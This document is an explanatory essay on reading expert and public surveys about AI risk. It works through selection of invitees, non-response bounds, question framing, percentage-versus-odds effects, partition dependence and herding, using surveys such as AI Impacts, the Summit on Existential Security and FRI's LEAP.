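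The 3% is also consistent with the 5% median from 2023, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of eleven scenarios. Ordinary AI researchers seem to have different priorities from safety specialists, but it would be wrong to report that only 3% of those researchers take extinction seriously.

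#### Familiarity and concern

Specialists might be more worried because they know more, or because worry led them to specialise. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics in machine learning, but also about ten safety researchers. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. A panel split equally between safety researchers and academics would average 2.42, so an organiser could turn the academics' mild agreement into disagreement by changing the mix.

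Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better tended to be less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else.

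Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. But worried people are also more likely to read about what worries them, and Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that reading changes people's views. Participants' views barely changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, though this is a weak test of what years of study might do. The comparison between professions is also weak, because most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme, which funded the study.

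An official can check any definition of "expert" by asking whether a competent person who thinks the risk is negligible could have met the poll's entry rule.

### Who gets an invitation

Organisers rarely invite everyone who meets their definition of an expert. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 Summit, in February of that year, and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median respondent saw a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention, and that leaving out those who withheld consent added another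 bias.

The survey's most quotable results came from asking whether the community working on existential risks should, on the current margin, devote more or less money and staff to each of several problems. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The strongest support was for work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 answered "more" or "much more", and the average score was +0.78. Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own take control, averaged −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources. On this problem, people who expected AI capable of doing nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

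Respondents could also choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. Random choices would have given each sub-field about 21%. Respondents may have thought technical research already had enough money compared with the others, so its low rank doesn't show that they considered it unimportant.

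#### The dispute over the Summit survey

When the results appeared, one critic described the process as an echo chamber. According to the critic, the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and gave them a reading list that favoured memos by high-status members of the community. Several of these memos urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the beliefs of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

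The same critic thought the question about marginal resources was ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and favored more resources for everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where any increase required a cut elsewhere. Mixing these two readings could produce an average of −0.14 even if nobody thought work on misaligned AI was overfunded in absolute terms.

An organiser conceded in reply that an event on existential risk had selected for people concerned about it. Some people had also answered the survey after seeing talks and some of the most popular memos that stressed AI-enabled human takeover. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ordering them by attendees' votes. Memos calling for more attention to the dangers of AI that obeys its users did well in that vote, while some of the organisers' own picks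 did less well. The organiser had commissioned the survey partly because of existing disagreements about resources, so many attendees would have thought about the question beforehand. Many had probably also answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser lacked full data. The organiser therefore considered the effect real but smaller than the critic implied, and thought the summary of where attendees agreed was roughly accurate. In the organiser's view, the main lesson of the survey was how widely attendees' views varied.

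The votes are weak evidence on this point, because the voters were the same selected group and may have read the highlighted memos first. The organisers could get better evidence from the timing, by comparing answers given before the memos went up with those given afterwards. If the answers were similar, the memos probably made little difference.

A second commenter thought the reply had missed the main objection, that the Summit favoured one of several schools of thought concerned with existential risk. This commenter listed five others, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people around the AI company Anthropic. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five were decently represented. The second commenter also complained that an average over such a large gathering mixes a few real leaders with many people who are not. If so,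 the word "leaders" in the summary is an overstatement.

Readers can often spot this filter by checking how many people were invited and why. They also need to know how many attended, because the 59 were only those who agreed to publication. If 120 people attended, for example, the true share of supporters could be anywhere from 36%, if the 43 were the only ones, to 87%, if all 61 people with missing answers also agreed.

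### Who replies

When a survey goes to a whole profession, the organisers have little control over who is asked, but the recipients still decide whether to answer. The 2023 survey is part of a series by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. The team collected about 21,800 names from six leading AI conferences and journals, found email addresses for 20,066, and reached 18,459. Of these, 3,270 opened the survey and 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

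In a comment on AI Impacts' summary of the results, one reader argued that a 15% response rate was too low to show what AI researchers in general think. Researchers unconcerned about AI risk might have ignored the survey, and they would have answered it differently. The reader pointed out that some medical journals want response rates above 60%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, denies that the rate was low. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that the team did at least as well as others in its position, but it doesn't answer the objection, because non-response could distort all large surveys of busy professionals.

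The team's own checks are more persuasive:

- The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In 2022 the team had also tried different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. The initial response rate was 8% to 9% with every combination, although this was not a careful experiment.
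- About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have left because they objected to questions about extinction.
- The team looked up details of people who had not replied. Women had responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and those who did had less extreme expectations, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia had responded at 84% of the rate, and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Correcting for this second gap would make the results slightly more alarming.
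- Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

The last check makes it hard to argue that committed safety advocates produced the 5% figure. Researchers who find speculation about AI's future silly could still have biased the results by deleting the email. AI Impacts accepts that some people decline because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be around 10% of non-respondents. On one question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. If everyone who declined because of their opinions would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled respondents, the 58% would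 fall only to 53%.

AI Impacts has since released its 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarizing them as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. It gives no response rate, which readers would need before treating the new figures as the profession's view.

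#### Comparing response rates

Teams calculate response rates differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for their broad survey, while AI Impacts gives the same survey a rate of 4%. Both figures are correct. O'Donovan's team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. Counting everyone who started gives 7.6%, and counting only those in the analysis gives 4.3%. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which 3,270 people opened, would have a rate of about 18% by the first method.

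| Survey | People invited | Answers analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 18,459 who published at six leading venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Field | 1,090, mostly authors at one leading conference | 111 | 10% |

O'Donovan and colleagues offered respondents no payment, and acknowledge that the people interested in their questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to forecast extinction, and note that its organisers focus on existential risk. That may be a reason to examine its questions closely, but their own survey is even more exposed to non-response bias. Its larger sample doesn't help, because 4,000 people recruited in the same way would be about as unrepresentative as 400.

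### How far the silent could move the result

Readers can calculate the largest effect non-response could have had on a poll's result. Let *r* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold some view, and *m* the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share in the whole invited group is then *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *m*. The value of *m* is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the share in the whole group must lie between *r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*).

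If 15% of the people asked reply and half of those hold the view, the true share among everyone asked could be anywhere from 7.5% (0.15 × 0.5), if none of the others hold it, to 92.5% (7.5% + 85%), if all of them do. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply. Even a unanimous sample would prove only that at least 15% hold the view. With a response rate of 60%, the medical journals' threshold, an even split among respondents would still leave a range of 30% to 70%.

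These bounds are useful as a warning but not as an estimate, because they allow for the possibility that for every respondent who holds a view, five or more nonrespondents all reject it. A more realistic approach is to ask how much more likely people with a certain view would have to be to reply before the conclusion changed. If *s* is the share of respondents who hold the view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is *s* ÷ (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). The table applies this formula to the 2023 question about extremely bad outcomes.

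| How likely the more worried were to reply, compared with others | True share giving at least a 5% chance | True share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| Twice | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 32% | 17% |

A reader who defended the survey in the discussion beneath AI Impacts' summary made a similar calculation. The largest differences between groups, such as academics and industry staff, were about 1.5-fold, and this reader found a threefold difference implausible given such a vague invitation. A 1.5-fold difference would push the median just below 5%, so the claim that the typical researcher gives extinction at least a 5% chance is less secure than AI Impacts suggests. Even with a threefold difference, one researcher in six would still give a chance of 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome. That would refute the claim that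 nobody who works on AI is worried, which AI Impacts gives as one reason for doing the survey. The bias could equally run the other way, in which case the survey would understate concern.

### When an unrepresentative panel is still useful

Who was asked and who answered matters most when someone claims to know what "AI researchers" think. An official who wants to know how dangerous something is may learn more from 25 well-informed people than from a perfectly representative sample of the profession. Most authors at AI conferences have never studied catastrophic risk. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so a representative sample mostly collects first impressions.

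Choosing people for their knowledge is different from choosing them for their conclusions. A ministry that wants to know whether AI could soon automate AI research has good reason to ask staff at leading companies, who may have seen unreleased models but may also be too enthusiastic about their employers' products. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, which is a reason to ask both groups. But if organisers invite only people who already consider a risk grave, the panel will call it grave whether or not it is, so its agreement is not evidence that the risk is grave.

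An answer deserves more weight when it differs from what the selection of the panel would lead us to expect. The Summit's 25% median for extinction or disempowerment is roughly what we would expect from people who work full-time on preventing those outcomes. Their reluctance to spend more on preventing misaligned AI takeover is more surprising, and they are well placed to know which parts of their own field have enough money. However, the memos and the ambiguous question weaken this evidence.

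A biased sample can also reveal a trend, provided the bias stays about the same. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved up to 2047. The 2023 survey added four new venues, but the answers of researchers from the original two were very similar to those of the full sample. Comparing surveys by different teams is much riskier. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Researchers may well have changed their minds after three years of rapid progress, but a different question and a different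 set of respondents could produce the same increase.

### Reducing selection effects

The easiest remedy is to publish the invitation list, or at least the rule for drawing it up, along with how many people from each group were invited, declined and replied. The Summit's organisers could also have asked respondents which school of thought they belonged to and reported the results for each school separately, as they did for people with earlier and later forecasts of advanced AI.

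Paying people can raise response rates, but it doesn't always. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. In the earlier survey, an offer of $100 had not helped and may have lowered the response rate. Payment can also reduce bias even when it attracts few additional respondents, because people who answer for the money don't need to be as interested in the subject.

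A better use of a large budget might be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and follow up with bigger payments, phone calls and personal requests. AI Impacts mentions paying some people much more as a possible improvement. Suppose the original response rate is 15%, 60% of the follow-up group eventually reply, and half of the respondents in each round hold a given view. The worst-case range then shrinks from 7.5–92.5% to about 33–67%, before allowing for sampling error. The follow-up would also show whether reluctant respondents think differently from eager ones, which extra replies from eager ones cannot show.

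Reweighting takes even less work. If women are 10% of the invited group but reply at 66% of the overall rate, they make up only 6.6% of the sample, so an analyst can count each woman's answer about one and a half times. Even if women's average answer differed from men's by ten percentage points, reweighting would move the overall average by only about a third of a point. It also corrects only for characteristics that the analyst knows for the whole invited group, such as sex, country or employer. If worried women are more likely to reply than unworried women, giving women more weight won't correct that bias.

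Invitation-only panels can include critics on purpose. In the argument over the Summit, the commenter who listed the missing schools of thought proposed checking whether the organisers had invited each school's sharpest critics of the prevailing view. Critics can expose weak arguments and may know things the others don't. But the organisers decide how many critics to invite, so averaging their answers with everyone else's would give a number that depends on the guest list. Reporting the critics' answers separately, with their reasons, is more informative.

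## Checking the wording and the list of options

Even a well-chosen panel can give very different answers to two versions of the same question. When a change in the wording, the scale or the list of options changes the answers, this is called a framing effect. The cleanest way to measure one is a split-sample test, in which organisers randomly assign respondents to different versions of the question. Random groups hold similar views on average, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the question.

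### Two descriptions of one milestone

Grace and colleagues built tests of this kind into their 2023 survey of AI researchers. They asked 1,714 people when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A different random group of 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the researchers called "full automation of labor". They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

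The combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines mastering all tasks by 2047, and the same chance of them mastering all occupations by 2116. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

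Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations group gave later dates than the tasks group, but they suggest several possible reasons. The occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case may well give a later date for all occupations. The survey told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or imagined real employers replacing staff despite the instruction not to. Organisers could easily test the effect of question order by asking half of the occupations group the general question before the specific ones.

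The same survey also tested two ways of asking when a milestone would be reached. Half of the respondents estimated its probability by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities, or roughly 2057 and 2040. The researchers did not know which version was more accurate, so they weighted them equally, and the published date of 2047 lies between the two groups' answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, also gave each respondent one format or the other. There is some experimental evidence that people answer more reliably when the probabilities are fixed, but that doesn't show that the earlier date is right.

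Distant dates, such as 2116, also depend partly on the choice of statistical method. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If the last date on the form is 50 years away and a respondent thinks a milestone is unlikely by then, the curve's shape determines when the probability reaches 50%.

The shift towards earlier dates since the 2022 survey is much better supported than the dates themselves, because even the fixed-years format gave a shorter wait than the 2022 combined forecast (34 years against 37). An official could reasonably conclude that researchers had come to expect earlier dates, but would have little idea whether to plan for 2040, 2057 or the next century.

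### Percentages and odds

A change of scale can have a far larger effect when the probabilities are small. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the 6% median of the tournament's experts.

FRI then showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave their own estimates by filling in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer for extinction was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

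If a government multiplied these probabilities by a world population of 8 billion, it would get 400 million expected deaths from the percentage and about 530 from the odds. The first figure would justify almost any expense, while the second would rank extinction below many ordinary causes of death.

There are two obvious explanations. People may treat a percentage scale as running from 1 to 99, so that "very unlikely" becomes 1% or 5%. Or the lightning and presidency examples may have lowered the answers by suggesting that a rare event should have odds of one in millions. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result can't separate the two effects. A better experiment would have four groups, pairing each format (percentages or odds) with either rare or common examples. If the examples lower the answers, both groups with rare examples will give tiny numbers,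 and if the format does, both groups using odds will.

Most people have probably never formed a belief as precise as either number, and each form of the question gave them a different hint about where to start. It would therefore be wrong to treat 1 in 15 million as what the public really believes.

The size of the effect surprised FRI's staff. One employee, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had existing views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a critic pointed out that a factor of 750,000 could shrink a great deal and still be large. An effect a thousandth of that size would still be a factor of 750, enough to turn 3% into 1 in 25,000. The follow-up covered only the public, so it doesn't directly measure how far experts' answers would move.

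Estimates of small probabilities are unstable even when the scale stays the same. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. A poll about extinction asks them to think about such an event. FRI planned to test whether skilled forecasters could do better by judging whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike.

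Readers of the post suggested other remedies. An organiser could first ask people to choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Software could also show respondents what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction by any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction by a natural pandemic has attributed four-fifths of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to reconsider.

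The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which would require the death of about 99.99994% of the population. Another reader noted that many forecasters may have pictured a disaster that killed 99.99%, which would leave 800,000 people alive. Asking separately about losses of 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on would show whether respondents distinguish catastrophe from extinction.

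### The dispute over "slow" progress

The list of options can suggest an answer too. FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts and forecasters. One of its first questions presented three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. In November 2025 a critic objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious and that there was no option below it.

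In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can book a week's family holiday and write a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major label. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans. The critic thought even this scenario had less than a 0.1% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

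One of the report's researchers replied that respondents had to decide which scenario best matched reality, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described should have counted that as "slow". The instructions acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions, or expect AI to improve quickly in some areas and slowly in others. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and tired respondents give worse answers. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

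A commenter found that last view astonishing and sensibly concluded that if people disagree about what AI can do today, a single question about future progress mixes that disagreement with their forecasts. The commenter suggested adding an option for no significant improvement since 2025 and a separate question about current abilities. FRI had tried a version with a section on current abilities, but every addition takes more of respondents' time.

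FRI was right about how a careful respondent should answer. But readers of the results cannot tell how much of the share under "slow" stands for stagnation and how much for impressive progress that the organisers called slow. Respondents also take cues from the labels about which views are normal, and someone who expects stagnation may feel eccentric if no option describes it. Progress in software and mathematics has since been much faster than the critic expected, but the question is still flawed, because a good list includes options for mistaken forecasts as well as correct ones.

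#### A vote share is not a probability

The dispute exposed a more serious error. FRI had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The critic first pointed out that these could only be the chances that each scenario would be the best match of the three, and FRI agreed to add the qualification. It then turned out that FRI had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so the figures were predictions of panelists' choices rather than probabilities of the scenarios.

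Forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, the share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected vote share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. FRI planned to score the answers by squared error, and an expert who wants to minimise that should write 26%. One who wants to minimise the absolute error should write 10%, the more likely of the two vote shares. One who skims the question will probably write 20%. Since the same belief can lead to any of these answers, readers can't infer the belief from the answer.

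There was a real risk that respondents would misread the question, because it and its scenarios ran to about three and a half pages. One of them, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. FRI had already excluded another question, about students' use of AI, because too many people had misunderstood it.

FRI chose the unusual format partly so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. FRI's researchers also argued that a stubborn expert's prediction of what colleagues will say can be more useful than the expert's own opinion. Election polls give this idea some support. In 345 polls on US presidential races between 1952 and 2008, voters reported both how they would vote and who they thought would win. In 77 of these polls, only one of the two questions pointed to the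 winner, and in 60 of those it was the question about who would win. But those voters were predicting a definite event, while LEAP's panellists had to predict other people's opinions about a loosely described one.

By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report and its online summary to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. One of the researchers argued that the error had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. The critic who had worked through the mathematics called this a fair point and noted that the dispute concerned only one of 18 questions. The description is now accurate, but we still can't tell from it which question each respondent had in mind. An official should not use the 23% as a probability, or even as a very reliable forecast of the vote.

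The critic's proposed replacement would keep the benefits of scoring. Organisers would ask for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that the scenario will be the panel's most common choice. They could also ask what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The first answer would give the expert's opinion, and FRI could score the others.

### Fifty practices that nearly everyone supports

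A list can also give respondents too few reasons to disagree. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

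The average was positive for every statement. For a typical practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. The averages ranged from 0.4, for notifying other AI companies before releasing a powerful model, to 1.9, for assessing a model's risks before release. From this rough ranking, a regulator could fairly conclude that risk assessments have broader support than notifying competitors. But the five most popular practices all scored 1.8 or 1.9, too close for a sample of 51 to rank them.

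Stronger agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher priority. An expert can strongly agree that companies should pay people who find flaws in their systems and still think this would do little to prevent a disaster. Respondents did not have to choose between practices, and the statements did not mention costs.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised the level of agreement. Few people would oppose the statement that companies should take "adequate measures" against espionage, for example. Another statement was that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Someone who would pause at the first sign that a model can help write malicious software could agree with this, and so could someone who would pause only if the model were about to escape human control. The statements also gave no dates, so some respondents may have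 been thinking of the following year and others of a time when AGI was near.

Every statement was worded so that agreeing meant companies should do more. This matters because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, especially when they answer quickly. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating. The researchers could have measured the tendency to agree by giving half of the panel some reversed statements, such as "companies may release a powerful model without an outside audit".

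Respondents from AI companies agreed more on average (1.54) than those from universities (1.16), although the companies would bear the costs. But they seemed less enthusiastic than others about some of the more demanding practices. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development, against 1.9 for everyone else, and 0.5 on notifying governments before release, against 1.5 for academics. The groups were too small to rule out chance, but the disagreements might have been sharper if the questionnaire had been more concrete.

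The researchers regard the broad agreement as a strength because they wanted to find ideas that others could develop into standards. The survey works well for that purpose, since it identifies proposals that few specialists would oppose. This is useful to a regulator drafting a long list of requirements, but the survey is a poor guide for a regulator with the staff to enforce only three of them.

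### Formats that force a choice

Public surveys show how much question format can change a risk's apparent importance. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI. To replicate and extend the poll, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked people to name threats in their own words, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. Rethink Priorities points out that an open question prevents people from choosing a risk they had never considered until they saw it on a list.

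The samples differed, so the wording may not explain the whole contrast. But all of these results could describe one population in which many people find it plausible that AI could cause extinction, few consider it the leading danger, and not many think of it unprompted. So a campaigner could quote the 44% and an opponent the 4%, both from genuine polls.

Organisers who want an order of priority can choose from several formats. For example, five experts might each divide 100 points among three policies according to how much good each policy would do. Three might give 40 points to audits, 35 to security and 25 to incident reporting, while the other two give 80 to security, 15 to reporting and 5 to audits. The table shows the result each format would produce from these views, assuming that all five experts favour all three policies.

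| Format | What respondents do | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | Judge each policy separately | A three-way tie, with 100% support for each | Supporting a policy costs nothing |
| Forced choice | Pick one | Audits win by 3 votes to 2 | Second choices disappear |
| Ranking | Put all policies in order | Security wins with 7 points, against 6 for audits and 2 for reporting (2 for first place, 1 for second) | Small and large gaps count the same, and long lists are tiring |
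| Budget allocation | Divide a fixed sum | Security gets 53% of the money, audits 26% and reporting 21% | People may spread the money evenly to save effort |
| Best-worst scaling | Pick the best and the worst from a short list | Security scores +2, audits +1 and reporting −3 ("best" votes minus "worst" votes) | Some policy must win, even if all are poor |

The respondents' opinions are the same in every row, but audits rank first, second or tied for first depending on the row. Forced choice suits a decision that allows only one option. For most budgets, it discards too much information because it ignores how strongly the two dissenters prefer security.

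Asking respondents to allocate a budget comes closest to the decision a funder has to make, but only if the organisers specify the budget. In the Summit survey, respondents could ask for more resources without saying where the money would come from. An instruction such as "divide an additional $100 million, with existing spending unchanged" removes that ambiguity. It also prevents respondents from giving money to a policy merely because it is important, when it may already have all the funding it can use.

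For a long list, best-worst scaling is probably the best choice, because ranking 50 practices would exhaust almost anyone. Organisers could divide the 50 at random into ten sets of five and have each expert mark the best and worst in every set, which takes only 20 choices. These two marks settle seven of the ten possible comparisons in a set, since the best practice ranks above the other four and the worst ranks below the remaining three. With a fresh random division for each of 51 experts, every practice would appear 51 times, alongside different practices each time. Organisers should then ask the experts whether each leading practice is worth doing at all.

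### Equal shares on the severity scale

When people divide points or probabilities among categories, the number of categories can influence the result. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this partition dependence. They suggested that people start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. In their experiments, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

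A simple formula shows how this could work. Let *p* be the probability a person would give after full reflection, *n* the number of categories and *w* the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 to 1. The person then reports a probability of (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* ÷ *n*. Suppose an expert's considered estimate of a catastrophe is 2%, and *w* is one quarter. The expert reports 6.5% on a form with five categories and 14% on a form with only two, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

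The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues may have been susceptible to this effect, because its panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An equal split would have put 20% on the top level, catastrophe. The panel's averages for the two catastrophes it rated most likely were 21.5% and 21.0%, suspiciously close to the equal split that people with no information would give.

This is only a hypothesis, and some of the study's results count against it. Many of the averages were well below 20%, including six below 10% under business as usual. With mitigations, the average for competitive dynamics was 7%. The pull alone would contribute *w* × 20%, so *w* can't have been more than 0.35 for that question. If the pull was equally strong under business as usual, the panel's considered estimate there would be at least 14.8%, close to the reported 16.6%.

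A pull towards 20% raises estimates below that figure and lowers those above it, so it could not have inflated the two highest averages. It would have made the risks look more alike than the experts thought they were. With *w* at one quarter, a reported 10% would correspond to a considered estimate of 6.7%, and any risk reported at between 10% and 12.5% would have a considered estimate below 10%. The finding that 18 of the 24 risks reached 10% is therefore more vulnerable to this effect than the figures for dangerous capabilities or weapons.

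A split-sample test could show whether the number of categories affects the answers. Half of a new panel would use the original five levels, and the other half would divide their points between "catastrophe", with the same definition, and "anything less". If the number of categories makes no difference, both groups should give catastrophe the same average probability. If *w* is one quarter, the two-category group's average should be 7.5 percentage points higher, because its equal share is 50% rather than 20%.

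The spread in the MIT panel's answers on dangerous capabilities suggests that such a test would need roughly 200 experts per group to have a good chance of detecting that gap for a single risk. This is more than the original study had, though combining answers for several risks would reduce the number needed.

### Checks to run before trusting a question

The most useful check is to compare answers to two wordings of the same question. Organisers can give random halves of the panel versions that differ in only one way, and publish both results. An official with a finished poll can look for another that asked similar people the question in different words. If the two versions give different numbers but lead to the same decision, the framing effect does little harm. If they lead to different decisions, averaging them would hide the problem, and the official should find out what respondents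 thought they were being asked.

The list should include "none of these", or for a scenario question "less than any of these". People who don't know need a separate option, because not knowing is different from rejecting the whole list. In the survey of AI companies' practices, 25.5% chose "I don't know" for adopting an enterprise risk management framework. Schuett and colleagues took this as a sign that they should have explained the term better. Without an "I don't know" option, some of these people would probably have guessed, and their guesses would have looked like lukewarm support.

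Each respondent should see the options in a different random order. Bored respondents may choose from the top of a list or stop reading before the end. Random order doesn't prevent this, but it spreads the advantage of being near the top evenly across the options. Levels of severity should stay in their natural order, although half of the panel can see them from worst to mildest. Organisers should also vary the order of the questions when an earlier one might influence a later one, as naming the last job to be automated may have done.

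A small pilot can catch misunderstandings that statistical analysis can't correct afterwards. A dozen people answer the draft and then explain in their own words what they thought each question meant. If one respondent in five would misread a question, the chance that at least one of the twelve does so is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If FRI's panellists had explained their answers about the three scenarios in this way, some would probably have described the chance of rapid progress, and FRI could have rewritten the question before anyone mistook a vote share for a probability.

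## Checking for herding in live votes and Delphi rounds

Experts who understand a question in the same way may still not answer it independently. Many have read the same papers, and at a meeting they often hear one another speak before they vote. Herding means moving one's answer towards what others have said for reasons other than better evidence, such as deference to a senior colleague or reluctance to stand out. It makes a panel look surer than its members' evidence justifies, and an official who sees only the final vote can't tell herding from real agreement.

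### Why 59 experts may count as three

Averaging helps because one person's overestimate tends to cancel out another's underestimate. But if everyone relies on the same mistaken forecast of computing power, they all err in the same direction, and adding more people doesn't reduce the error.

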